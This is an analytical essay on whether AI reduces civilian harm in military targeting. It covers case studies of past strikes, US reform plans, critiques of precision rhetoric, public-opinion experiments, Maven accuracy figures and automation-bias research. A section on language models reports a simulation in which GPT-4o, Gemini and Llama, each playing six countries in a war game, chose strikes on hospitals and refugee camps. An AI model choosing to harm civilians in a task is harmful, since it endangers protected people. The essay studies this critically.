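In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, the law professor Margulies identifies four kinds of barrier to reducing harm: poor access to technology, errors of judgement, failures of procedure, and weak training and institutions. AI mainly addresses the first, although he also thinks it could help targeting staff deliberate.

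The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed more than 40 people, involved all four. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the electronic copy loaded. The crew was looking for a Taliban building with an arched gate and an outer wall. The hospital had an arch and a wall, as many buildings do, and the crew took the match as proof that it was the target. The ground commander's staff had received the hospital's location before the decision to attack.

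Symbol-recognition software might not have helped. Devitt and colleagues count the hospital among those that displayed a red crescent, but the US investigation that Margulies cites found the charity's own flags and no red cross or red crescent. If so, a program that looked only for the standard symbols would have missed the hospital. The investigators proposed loading the no-strike list onto aircraft in advance, which needs no AI.

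Margulies traces both Kunduz and the 2021 Kabul strike to two common errors of judgement, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. The first is reading new facts as support for what one already believes, and the second is forgetting how common something is. In Kabul, the analysts knew that an earlier bomber had handed over a computer bag, and they saw the aid worker receive and hand over bags, as thousands of people in the city do every day. The team also failed to tell intelligence staff how soon it would strike, so those staff had less reason to hurry to share what they knew about civilians at the site.

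Haste doesn't fully explain either strike. By Margulies's account, the team had about an hour in Kunduz and eight hours in Kabul, enough time to consider another explanation. He also cites researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, who called training in avoiding civilian harm "negligible" in many US commands.

Better technology would have helped in some of these cases. The team that ordered a 2019 air strike in Baghuz, Syria, had been watching standard-definition video. According to *New York Times* reporting that Margulies cites, an operations centre in Qatar had a sharper picture of the same site, showing a few armed men near a large group of women and children. Here too, the military already had the better picture but had not got it to the people making the decision.

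Rebecca Crootof, who also teaches law, applied this reasoning to the war on Iran. After the strike on the school in Minab, many people asked whether an AI system had picked the target. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) argues that this is the wrong question, because the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed whether or not it used AI. Crootof thinks inadequate data probably led to the strike, but this is an informed guess, since the investigation was still open when she wrote.

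She warns that AI can produce bad results faster and in greater numbers, and that a human who approves each target may defer to the machine. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon for a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the icon over contrary data. In Margulies's account, by contrast, the officers expected an attack and discounted instruments showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. The two accounts are compatible, and they suggest that another correct signal on the screen might not have saved the aircraft.

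Crootof wants the military to use AI only where it is appropriate and to design the whole targeting procedure around what people and machines each do badly. She believes the military already has the tools to do this but lacks the commitment. Her headline separates the process from the AI more sharply than her argument does. A review process that works for 20 targets a day may fail at 340, roughly the daily average in the Iran campaign. If software makes that pace possible, the software is part of what went wrong.

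### The US plan of 2022

The most ambitious attempt at such an overhaul began in January 2022, when the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan for civilian harm mitigation and response. The term covers the staff, rules, data and training that a military uses to prevent, record and answer for harm to civilians. The resulting *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (Department of Defense, 2022) has 11 objectives. CIVIC (2022), which campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, welcomed it as an ambitious plan to overhaul American practice after more than 20 years of repeated harm.

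| Objective | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Leadership | A steering committee of senior officials |
| 2. Center of Excellence | A central office for research, training and advice to commands, with about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later |
| 3. Doctrine and training | War plans that describe civilian life in the area and the likely effect of operations on it |
| 4. Targeting | Teams that study the civilian surroundings, eventually with an intelligence analyst, a specialist in local society, a civil engineer and an urban planner at each major command |
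| 5. Misidentification | Training against cognitive bias; "red teams" that challenge the prevailing view |
| 6. Data | One platform for information on civilian harm across the department |
| 7. Investigations | Common procedures; dedicated assessment cells |
| 8. Response | Condolence payments, medical care, repairs, public acknowledgement |
| 9. Support for partners | Conditions on military cooperation where appropriate |
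| 10. Joint operations | Shared information and planning with allies |
| 11. Staff | 166 initial full-time posts |

Several measures address the failures Margulies describes. In Kabul, a red team of independent staff acting as devil's advocate might have asked how many people in the city were carrying bags that day. The fifth objective also required each command to publish a policy on how certain its staff must be of a target's location and function.

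The data platform was meant to supply the learning loops. The Department of Defense conceded that it had never had a comprehensive database of civilian harm. The new one would combine operational records, investigations, payments and lessons learned, and the public could submit information. The department also planned to bar anyone directly involved in an incident from leading its assessment. Assessors would consider outside sources and apply a "more likely than not" standard. RAND had found that American investigators often demanded stronger proof than this standard requires before they accepted a report of civilian harm.

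AI is a very small part of the plan. One action under the fourth objective required the department's research office to report on weapons and information systems that could reduce civilian harm, including emerging technologies such as AI and augmented reality. Crootof writes that the plan included instructions to use AI tools to minimise risk, but this action required only a report on what might be useful. Another action, which doesn't mention AI, may matter more for software like Maven. It required databases on civilian life to feed into the military's command systems, and those systems to save a digital record of operations for later inquiries.

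The plan has less detail on accountability, which Devitt and colleagues wanted overhauled along with targeting decisions. Commands were to give guidance on the measures they could take after an incident, "where appropriate". Crootof goes further and proposes creating ways to compensate civilians for accidents in war.

The department also stated in a footnote that the law did not require any of these measures. Margulies disagrees. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and he argues that this duty binds the state as well as the officer who plans an attack. An officer can't fix the military's supply system while preparing a strike, so a death that better equipment would have prevented may involve no violation by any individual. On Margulies's reading, the state must make a good-faith effort to close such gaps. He admits that good faith is a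 relaxed standard and that states may choose their own methods. The difference matters because a government can drop a policy more easily than a legal duty, and by Crootof's account the department later scrapped this policy.

### Slow reform and fast procurement

One objection is that reform takes years and the software is already in use. Urizzi notes in *United States, The US Plan to Mitigate Civilian Harm in Armed Conflicts*, a case study for the ICRC, that the steps in the plan were to take four years. The Center of Excellence was due to reach full capability only in the 2025 fiscal year. If an alert could save a family this year, a government that waits for new doctrine before using it is letting preventable deaths happen.

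Devitt and colleagues treat the arrival of AI on the battlefield as a given and ask how to limit the risks, without asking anyone to wait. Not all reform is slow, either. Troops in Iraq changed their checkpoint procedures in mid-2005, after half a year of bad figures, and loading a no-strike list before take-off is routine.

But the quick reforms happened in wars that lasted for years, with time to count, analyse and correct. A headquarters that began tracking civilian harm on the first day of a 38-day air campaign might barely see a pattern before the end. For a short, intense war, armies have to do most of their learning beforehand, through the slow institutional loop. The objection is therefore strong in such wars. An army that hasn't done this work can't catch up in time, and a simple alert may be the only improvement it can still make.

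The other worry is that "part of an overhaul" becomes an excuse for buying the tool first. A defence ministry can sign the software contract now and promise better procedures later. The paper by Devitt and colleagues carries this risk too. The next steps it lists are the design, trial and technical development of a communications network for sharing information about protected sites. It does not list changes to who approves strikes or who answers for them.

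Reform also had a weak start in the American budget process. The department planned to request the first money for the Center of Excellence and the data platform as an "unfunded requirement", a need the regular budget did not cover. Officials had to write a detailed justification so that the request could "compete favorably among other DoD priorities". Targeting software is easier to justify because commanders want it for fighting.

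The phrase also makes the position hard to refute. If the tool fails, supporters can always say that the overhaul was incomplete. To make the position testable, they would have to name the reforms that must be in place before a force starts using the tool. The cases above suggest that these could include a running count of civilian harm and its causes, a named office that keeps the no-strike data current, and a written reason whenever someone overrides a warning. A force with such a count could also give the tool to some units before others and compare the results. The Afghan reforms relied on a count kept in a spreadsheet, so a force could start one before buying the tool.

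## The case that promises of precision make violence easier to accept

Advocates of warning software and advocates of targeting reform both want armies to make fewer mistakes, but a third group of researchers, mostly in law and the social study of technology, thinks this aim can itself do harm. They argue that when a government promises precise strikes, citizens and officers come to see civilian deaths as faults that engineers can fix, although many result from decisions about whom to attack and whether to attack at all. They worry about the legitimation of violence, which here means making the use of force seem acceptable by presenting it as precise, lawful or humane.

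### How a death becomes a technical fault

No single critic sets out the whole argument, but put together it has four steps:

1. Officials, officers and companies describe strikes as precise.
2. Their listeners expect such strikes to spare civilians, so when civilians die they assume that something malfunctioned, perhaps a sensor, a database or a tired analyst.
3. A malfunction calls for a repair, and the inquiry ends with better data, a better model or another check.
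4. Along the way, nobody has asked whether the attack was worth making, or why the people on the target list were on it.

Suppose a missile aimed at a low-ranking fighter's house kills the family next door. Investigators find that the satellite image used to plan the strike was three months old, and the ministry buys fresher images. The newer images might well save another family. But the investigators have not examined the decision to kill a low-ranking fighter at home in a crowded street, and the critics would say that this decision put the neighbours in danger.

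Law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett come closest to making the full argument in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). "Warification" is their word for how activities, places and technologies once seen as outside war become accepted parts of it. If software links a car's odd route or a node in a communication network to something hostile, staff may come to treat the car or node as a target. The result, they write, is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets".

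Critics who make this case fear that the debate will shrink to technical fixes, in which they include more oversight as well as better data and models. That puts them at odds with some reformers too, since a well-staffed targeting process can still serve a campaign that should not be happening. They want people to ask whether AI lowers the threshold for using force and widens the set of targets, though they don't want to keep it out of the armed forces altogether. Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran against the claim of precision, but that total depends on the number of strikes as well as the care taken over each.

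In *Rules of engagement*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, Cullen (2026) objects to treating civilian deaths as errors. Attackers sometimes strike civilians deliberately and sometimes accept deaths they foresee. Software settings can hide these choices. Someone has to set the level of confidence a system needs before it presents a person as a possible target, but on the screen that decision looks like an engineering detail. According to Cullen, Manson thinks pointing to policy choices shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use AI. Cullen seems right to reply that these people make the choices when they configure the system.

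In most of the collateral damage cases that CNA reviewed, nobody had expected any civilian harm, so the word "error" was often fair and this objection applies less widely. A critic could answer that commanders who keep bombing in towns know that some bombs will harm civilians, even if they can't predict which ones.

### Hitting the chosen point and being right about who is there

In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said one could argue that no earlier weapon had distinguished a terrorist from innocent civilians as well as the armed drone. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman (2020) argues that such claims conflate whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that person or place was a legitimate target. A missile that flies through the right window is accurate in the first sense even if the room is full of wedding guests,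 and better guidance would not make them a legitimate target.

The title echoes Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a 1990 study of nuclear missiles. Missile engineers had to show that a missile could fly thousands of miles and hit an identified military installation. In a drone campaign against people without uniforms, hitting the chosen spot is easier than identifying who is a combatant.

Besides misidentification, Suchman is concerned with bad profiles. An analyst can match a man to one correctly and still be wrong about him. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes how this became possible in Pakistan. Until early 2008, the United States launched drone strikes there only when it thought it had reliable intelligence on a high-profile terrorist. It then began "signature strikes" on groups of armed men whose location and behaviour suggested that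 they were insurgents. Many people in the region who had nothing to do with the insurgents also carried weapons and travelled in groups for safety.

CNA hopes that records of how civilians live and move could clear innocent people. Intelligence agencies have used the same kind of "pattern of life" analysis to find enemies. Suchman quotes a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". The software reduces actions to movement, and movement to changes between video frames, so it cannot directly detect the purpose of a journey. The same record could therefore help clear or condemn a driver, depending on what staff are looking for.

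Suchman also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed in air strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau identified 724 as civilians or children and 52 as high-profile targets. It listed the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, as "other". Civilians therefore made up between 22 per cent of the dead, if all of those 2,565 were fighters, and 98 per cent, if none were. Many were probably ordinary fighters, but nobody can say how precise the campaign was without knowing how many.

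In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, a short essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Suchman writes that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details outsiders need to assess whether their targeting systems are valid. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, extends the criticism to the data and argues that systems built on past records are biased towards action because their purpose is to act before a predicted threat appears.

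Suchman concludes, "There is no technological solution to this problem." That is true of deciding who ought to count as a target, which is a legal and political judgement, but it is too strong a claim about other errors in identifying people. Software that detects when a drone crew has started following the wrong car, for example, is a technical fix for a mistake about who is there. Suchman's main evidence also comes from campaigns against people without uniforms. In a war between regular armies, a column of tanks is easier to identify.

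### Law, numbers and labels

The critics see AI as the latest in a series of tools that have made war look more restrained than it was. Jochnick and Normand (1994) made this argument about law in *The Legitimation of Violence*. The American-led war against Iraq in 1991 was known as one of the cleanest and most legal in history, and coalition leaders repeatedly cited international law to praise their own restraint. Yet according to the article, most independent studies put the civilian death toll above 100,000. Jochnick and Normand argue that states deliberately wrote the laws of war to favour military necessity, so that the laws "have facilitated rather than restrained wartime violence".

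They also explain that a war is legal if it complies with a set of technical rules, but that many people who hear a war praised as legal take this to mean it was just. "Precise" can mislead in the same way, because people may take a weapon's ability to hit a point to mean that it spares the innocent. They are more careful about the effect in Iraq, writing only that the laws may have increased the destruction. A firmer claim would need some idea of how the coalition would have bombed without those laws.

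In an earlier article on proportionality, Dorsey traced the habit of treating harm as a number back to the Vietnam War. The US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked scientific but relied on subjective reports, and some people manipulated the data. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy", after the defence secretary of the time, for the assumption that what cannot be measured does not matter. In the same era, the United States began to use "collateral damage" as a euphemism for civilian harm. Its methods for estimating this damage focused first on infrastructure and later on deaths.

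These estimates were the basis for the casualty cut-off for senior review, which was sometimes zero expected deaths and for some operations reportedly thirty. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine by 2018. It was meant to send hard decisions upwards, not to define what was lawful. Dorsey worries that it also worked as an anchor. An officer with a forecast of nine deaths and a cut-off of ten might feel that the strike's legality was settled, although the law sets no such number. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the officer. *Probabilities towards death*, an article on American targeting algorithms, describes a broader change from practical judgement to a "computational techno-ethics", in which the United States appears ethical because its weapons are advanced.

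*Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021), a written conversation among six scholars including Suchman, applies similar reasoning to software. The scholars use "algorithmic violence" to mean the ways in which algorithmic systems feed particular forms of violence, and justify violent acts or change which ones people regard as legitimate. Rune Saugmann, one of the six, examines how computer vision learns. Engineers train it on labelled images and call the labels "ground truth", although each label records someone's interpretation. Once a system has learned from a picture labelled "fighter", an officer who later sees a box around a man on the screen has no sign that the category began as someone's interpretation.

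### What experiments have found

The critics argue mostly from history and language. Political scientists have tested part of their argument in experiments, mostly with American participants and about drones. Walsh (2015) proposed in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* that precision makes people less tolerant of civilian deaths because it leads them to expect fewer.

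Walsh and Schulzke tested this idea in the summer of 2013. They randomly assigned Americans to read one of four invented news stories about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. In two stories, the military would use accurate missiles fired from a drone or a crewed aircraft, and civilians had made up 3 per cent of those killed in similar strikes. In the other two, aircraft would drop bombs from high altitude, and the civilian share had been 35 or 50 per cent. Everyone then learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

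| Average response | Drone, 3% | Crewed aircraft, 3% | Bombs, 35% | Bombs, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support before the strike (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | 2.36 | 2.32 | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Change in satisfaction after news of civilian deaths (five-point scale) | Fell 0.63 | Fell 0.59 | Rose 0.09 | Rose 0.09 |
| Compensation for each victim's family (approximate) | $30,000 | $27,000 | $28,000 | $27,000 |
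| Importance of an apology (1 = very important, 5 = not at all) | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.06 |

Precision clearly made the attack more acceptable in advance, moving the average rating from disapproval to slight approval. Whether the aircraft had a pilot made no real difference. But the readers who had expected a clean strike were also the most disappointed when civilians died. Those who had read about the drone wanted to pay the families slightly more than those who had read about bombs, although they did not consider an apology more important.

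This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the promise of precision makes people indifferent to the dead. It also helps victims' advocates, who can judge a government that promised precision by that promise. But Walsh and Schulzke asked about support only before the strike, so the deaths may not have undone the support gained by promising precision.

The experiment has another weakness as a test of legitimation. In the stories, accurate missiles were also expected to cause far fewer civilian deaths, and it is sensible to prefer 3 per cent to 50 however the missiles are described. To test the effect of the description alone, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the expected deaths the same.

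Other work suggests that people do care about the deaths themselves. According to The American Prospect, Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online to find out whether they backed drone strikes because no troops were at risk, because the strikes succeeded or because few civilians died. Just Security, summarizing Walsh's research, reported that foreign civilian casualties reduced support the most, possibly even more than American military casualties did.

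Walsh and Schulzke ran a further experiment with stories about planned drone strikes in Yemen. They varied whether the military could be confident of avoiding civilians, whether the insurgents threatened the United States, and whether the story described the attack as a violation of international law, described it as a possible violation, or did not mention the law. Support fell when the plan put civilians at unnecessary risk, even if the insurgents were a direct threat, and it fell further when readers learned that the attack would be illegal. Law can therefore restrain opinion, but none of the stories assured readers that the attack was lawful, and Jochnick and Normand think this assurance makes violence acceptable.

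Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones help to build support for war, but that the effect is modest and well short of what a government would need to start wars with impunity. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), which replicates and extends their design in three experiments, argues that earlier studies may have overstated the effect. Leaders may choose drones for the conflicts in which ground troops would face the most danger, so the choice of weapon may depend partly on the kind of war.

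Research on how people judge civilian deaths also supports the critics. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes a dissertation by Roblin, who ran six survey experiments, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional. A government could therefore keep more public support by presenting foreseeable deaths as accidents. Roblin also found that people were still concerned about civilians when a strike had been militarily effective, though they reacted less strongly.

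Experiments on autonomous weapons are consistent with what the critics would predict. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf tested which arguments change public opinion on "killer robots". People disliked the weapons at first but, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the results, *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, quickly came to favour them when told that they were less likely than human-operated weapons to misidentify a target. Arguments about command responsibility or the indignity of being killed by a machine had little effect on opposition.

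Some of these findings may not hold in other settings. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experimenters have relied almost entirely on American respondents and have often described the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval. Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann designed a cross-national experiment for that reason.

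Software that only proposes targets has had less attention. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, the month before the campaign against Iran began. They asked how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI, including identifying targets for air strikes. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and in every country it was lowest for a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines that kill mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive.

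This was a survey, not an experiment, and its questions about the six uses did not mention precision or civilian deaths, so it can't show that mentioning either changes opinion. The results do suggest that public unease is mostly about weapons that act alone, so a system like Maven, in which a person gives the order, would avoid much of it.

Overall, the experiments support the claims that a promise of precision raises approval and that people forgive an accident more readily than a foreseen death. They don't support the idea that the public stops caring. None of these studies tested whether talk of errors draws attention away from whether to use force. The critics' argument also concerns officers, lawyers and ministers at least as much as voters, and online samples reveal little about how those officers, lawyers and ministers decide.

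### How far the replies succeed

The most direct reply is that restraint can save lives even if it also makes war look better. Nardin (1974), in *The Laws of War and Moral Judgment*, found it hard to have anything but mixed feelings about the laws of war, because something should keep brutality in check, yet the rules are compatible with terrible destruction and seem to condone violence by states whose aims are indefensible. Mixed feelings are not a reason to abolish the rules. If a weapon breaks off its attack on a clinic, the patients survive, even if officials later use the episode to present the war as humane.

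Most of the critics accept this. Jochnick and Normand say explicitly that they do not condemn the effort to humanise war, and that states may yet develop laws with effective limits. The reply therefore works against anyone who would reject protective tools because they are good publicity. It does not settle the worry that fewer deaths per strike may come with many more strikes, which is the central dispute about Israel's use of AI in Gaza. It also does not help people whom an attacker correctly identifies as fitting a targeting profile that should never have existed.

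A more damaging reply is that the same objection applies to every rule that makes war less cruel, including the ban on poison gas and the protection of the wounded, because each also makes war easier to defend. If that were enough to condemn a rule, the critics would have to prefer war without any such rules.

Kristina Irion, a legal scholar, raises a version of this objection with her co-authors in their discussion with Bellanova. She asks whether the critique becomes meaningless, for lack of a non-violent alternative, if most uses of data and computation count as inherently violent. She would reserve the word "violent" for algorithms that are intended to cause harm and do so, and use other terms for unfairness and exploitation. Saugmann answers that the wider term draws attention to practices that escape accountability because nobody would call them violent in the traditional sense. His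 example is YouTube, whose owner, without intending harm, built a system that helped spread extremism. This explains why one might want a broad concept but not where the concept stops, and on that point Irion has the stronger argument.

The critics could answer the objection by asking what a given restraint changes. In another exchange in Bellanova and colleagues, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Saugmann discuss their study of Western air coalitions, in which special teams check whether a strike falls within each country's mandate. If one country's mandate forbids the strike, an ally often carries it out instead. The check lets every member say it kept to its rules, even though the bomb still hits the same building. A ban on gas, by contrast, takes a weapon away from everyone who obeys it.

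By that standard, the tools in this debate differ. A weapon that can only abort an attack reduces a commander's options, although it may make the public more willing to approve the campaign. Software that proposes more targets, or makes a strike in a crowded street look safe enough to try, adds options. The reply therefore rebuts a general suspicion of rules and technology, but not the narrower complaint about tools that expand what an army is willing to attack.

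Suchman rejects the argument that debating whether militaries should adopt AI is pointless because they are adopting it anyway. She says talk of an inevitable arms race helps governments justify the spending, and she would put the money into diplomacy instead. Her one real case of refusal is Google, which announced in 2018, after employees protested, that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven. But the Pentagon gave the work to other companies, so the software was still built, and Google's own reluctance later faded, according to Cullen.

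This reply holds up well as a forecast, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the fact that armies are buying a tool doesn't settle which uses are acceptable or what officials may honestly claim for it. A government could buy Maven and still publish how many of the dead it never identified. It could also require an inquiry into civilian deaths to examine why the target was on the list, as well as how old the satellite image was.

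## Does AI reduce targeting errors in practice?

Advocates of warning software expect it to prevent mistakes, and most opponents accept that it might prevent some. Three kinds of evidence can help show whether it does. Tests of the software alone show how often it gives the right answer in particular conditions. Experiments with people who receive its advice show whether they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Only records of real operations can show whether a force that uses the software attacks fewer civilians by mistake.

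### Where the 60 per cent figure comes from

Writers often say that Maven is right about 60 per cent of the time and soldiers 84 per cent. The figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, which describes an exercise in North Carolina in the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

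The Kyiv Independent repeats Bloomberg's figures and specifies that they concern identifying a tank, a detail that later versions tend to drop. From various types of imagery, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in the war on Iran, because it predates the war by two years and covers only one kind of object. Maven has changed since then, including by adding a language model. The figure also doesn't measure the share of strikes that hit the right target, because staff can reject the software's suggestions.

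Other published accuracy figures vary widely by setting. A week after Maven's first combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, mentions models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. An army fighting somewhere new may not have these images yet, and the accuracy it measured in its last war is a poor guide to how the software will perform there.

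A single percentage also leaves out the error that matters most to civilians, which is mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. On a road with 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks, software that finds 60 per cent of the tanks would find 12. If it also mistook 1 per cent of the other 980 vehicles for tanks, it would flag about 10 cars and trucks, so nearly half of its "tanks" would be false. If it mistook 5 per cent, it would flag 49, and four out of five would be false. Matching the soldiers' 84 per cent would add about five real tanks without reducing the number of cars and trucks wrongly flagged. The reports on Maven don't give the rate of false labels.

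They give much better evidence that the software saves work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and only 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A small staff with software that misses four tanks in ten may still find far more tanks in a day than the same staff would by eye. That would increase output, but the share of wrong targets could rise or fall.

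### What language models choose to attack

The US military and its contractors are also building language models into tools that propose whole courses of action, a broader task than finding a tank in a picture. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined what such models would propose by testing three publicly available ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

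In each simulation, a single model plays six invented countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. Every turn, each country chooses up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half are messages, cyber operations and other measures short of a strike. The other half are strikes on five military targets such as an airbase, five "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power plant, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

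| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | about 17% | about 33% | about 67% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

The region made no significant difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets, but the models accepted more harm in later turns. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

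The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so these strikes were not misidentifications. They were also a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of the maximum. Picking at random from the menu would have produced 42. But an officer would want none, and a planning tool that suggests bombing a refugee camp once in a hundred proposals needs a reviewer alert enough to catch it.

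Drinkall acknowledges that making half the options on the menu strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The models also played governments, while targeting staff work under orders and with a lawyer present. Strikes on dual-use sites can be lawful, so the bottom row of the table shows how often a proportionality judgement would be needed, not how often the law was broken.

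By late 2026 these models are several generations old, and their rates shouldn't be applied to the leading models, which are far more capable. More capable models aren't necessarily more restrained, though, because Drinkall measured which targets a model was willing to hit, and that depends heavily on how its developer trained it. The finding most likely to last is the gap between Llama and Gemini under identical conditions. Because of that gap, an army has to test the particular model it intends to use, and test it again after an update.

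Woodcock and Dorsey argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) that some error is unavoidable in any AI targeting system, because the models work by statistical inference and can present false information with confidence. This is a good reason to reject promises of perfect software, but it doesn't show that the software makes more mistakes than human analysts, who also work from incomplete evidence and are sometimes confidently wrong.

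### Nobody has to test for a red cross

The most relevant test of protective AI would be whether targeting software recognises the signs that mark people and places as off limits. According to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, the US Department of Defense does not specifically require its targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

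The article also claims that protected emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data or count as background noise. This is an inference from data that mostly show combat and lawful targets, and the article reports no test in which Maven or another system failed to recognise a red cross. The inference is plausible, but emblems alone won't solve the related problem that software looking for military patterns may well find them in aid work. Aid organisations travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store goods in guarded compounds, use radios constantly and talk to armed groups to arrange safe passage. Many also use their own logos instead of the emblems that the Geneva Conventions protect.

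Just Security connects this to two strikes. In Kabul in 2021, the aid worker had loaded water jugs into the car before the drone fired. In southern Lebanon in November 2023, a family had also loaded water jugs into their car before an Israeli missile hit it, killing a grandmother and three granddaughters. Software trained on footage of car bombs might have flagged both scenes. But the article concedes that outsiders cannot know how the attackers selected these targets, so the two cases only illustrate how such an error could happen.

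The proposed remedy is a test that software would fail if it recommended a strike when a protected emblem was present. Commanders would also have to certify that a system takes account of the aid groups and civilian conditions in their region. In the Australian trials, software labelled red crosses on hospital tents, which suggests that developers could build to such a standard. Outsiders would learn more from published failure rates in rain, at night and in infrared than from any figure now available.

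### How people respond to a machine's advice

An accurate program can still lead to errors if people ignore it when it is right or obey it when it is wrong. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a drone game to study how people respond to unreliable advice. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

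| When the robot disagreed | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their answer | 58% of cases | 67% of cases |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice (all cases) | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 54% | 41% |

In the online experiment, people's final decisions were less accurate than coin tosses would have been. This follows from the design, because the robot objected at random to first judgements that were usually right, so most of its objections were wrong. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their minds in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent with a mute machine that used a text box.

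Nobody told the participants which answers had been correct, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. They weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task looks nothing like real military procedure. People who had first answered "civilian" were less willing to change their minds than people who had first answered "enemy", which is encouraging for protective AI because it suggests that advice to hold fire may be easier to accept than advice to shoot.

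In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to military work and a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random. Some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst.

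People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see a "beginner's bubble", in which people who know a little about the technology trust it without knowing enough to doubt it. Changing an answer isn't a mistake in itself, so it is more useful to look at whether the changes improved accuracy. Of the changes that affected accuracy among people who had done badly in practice rounds, only about half were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

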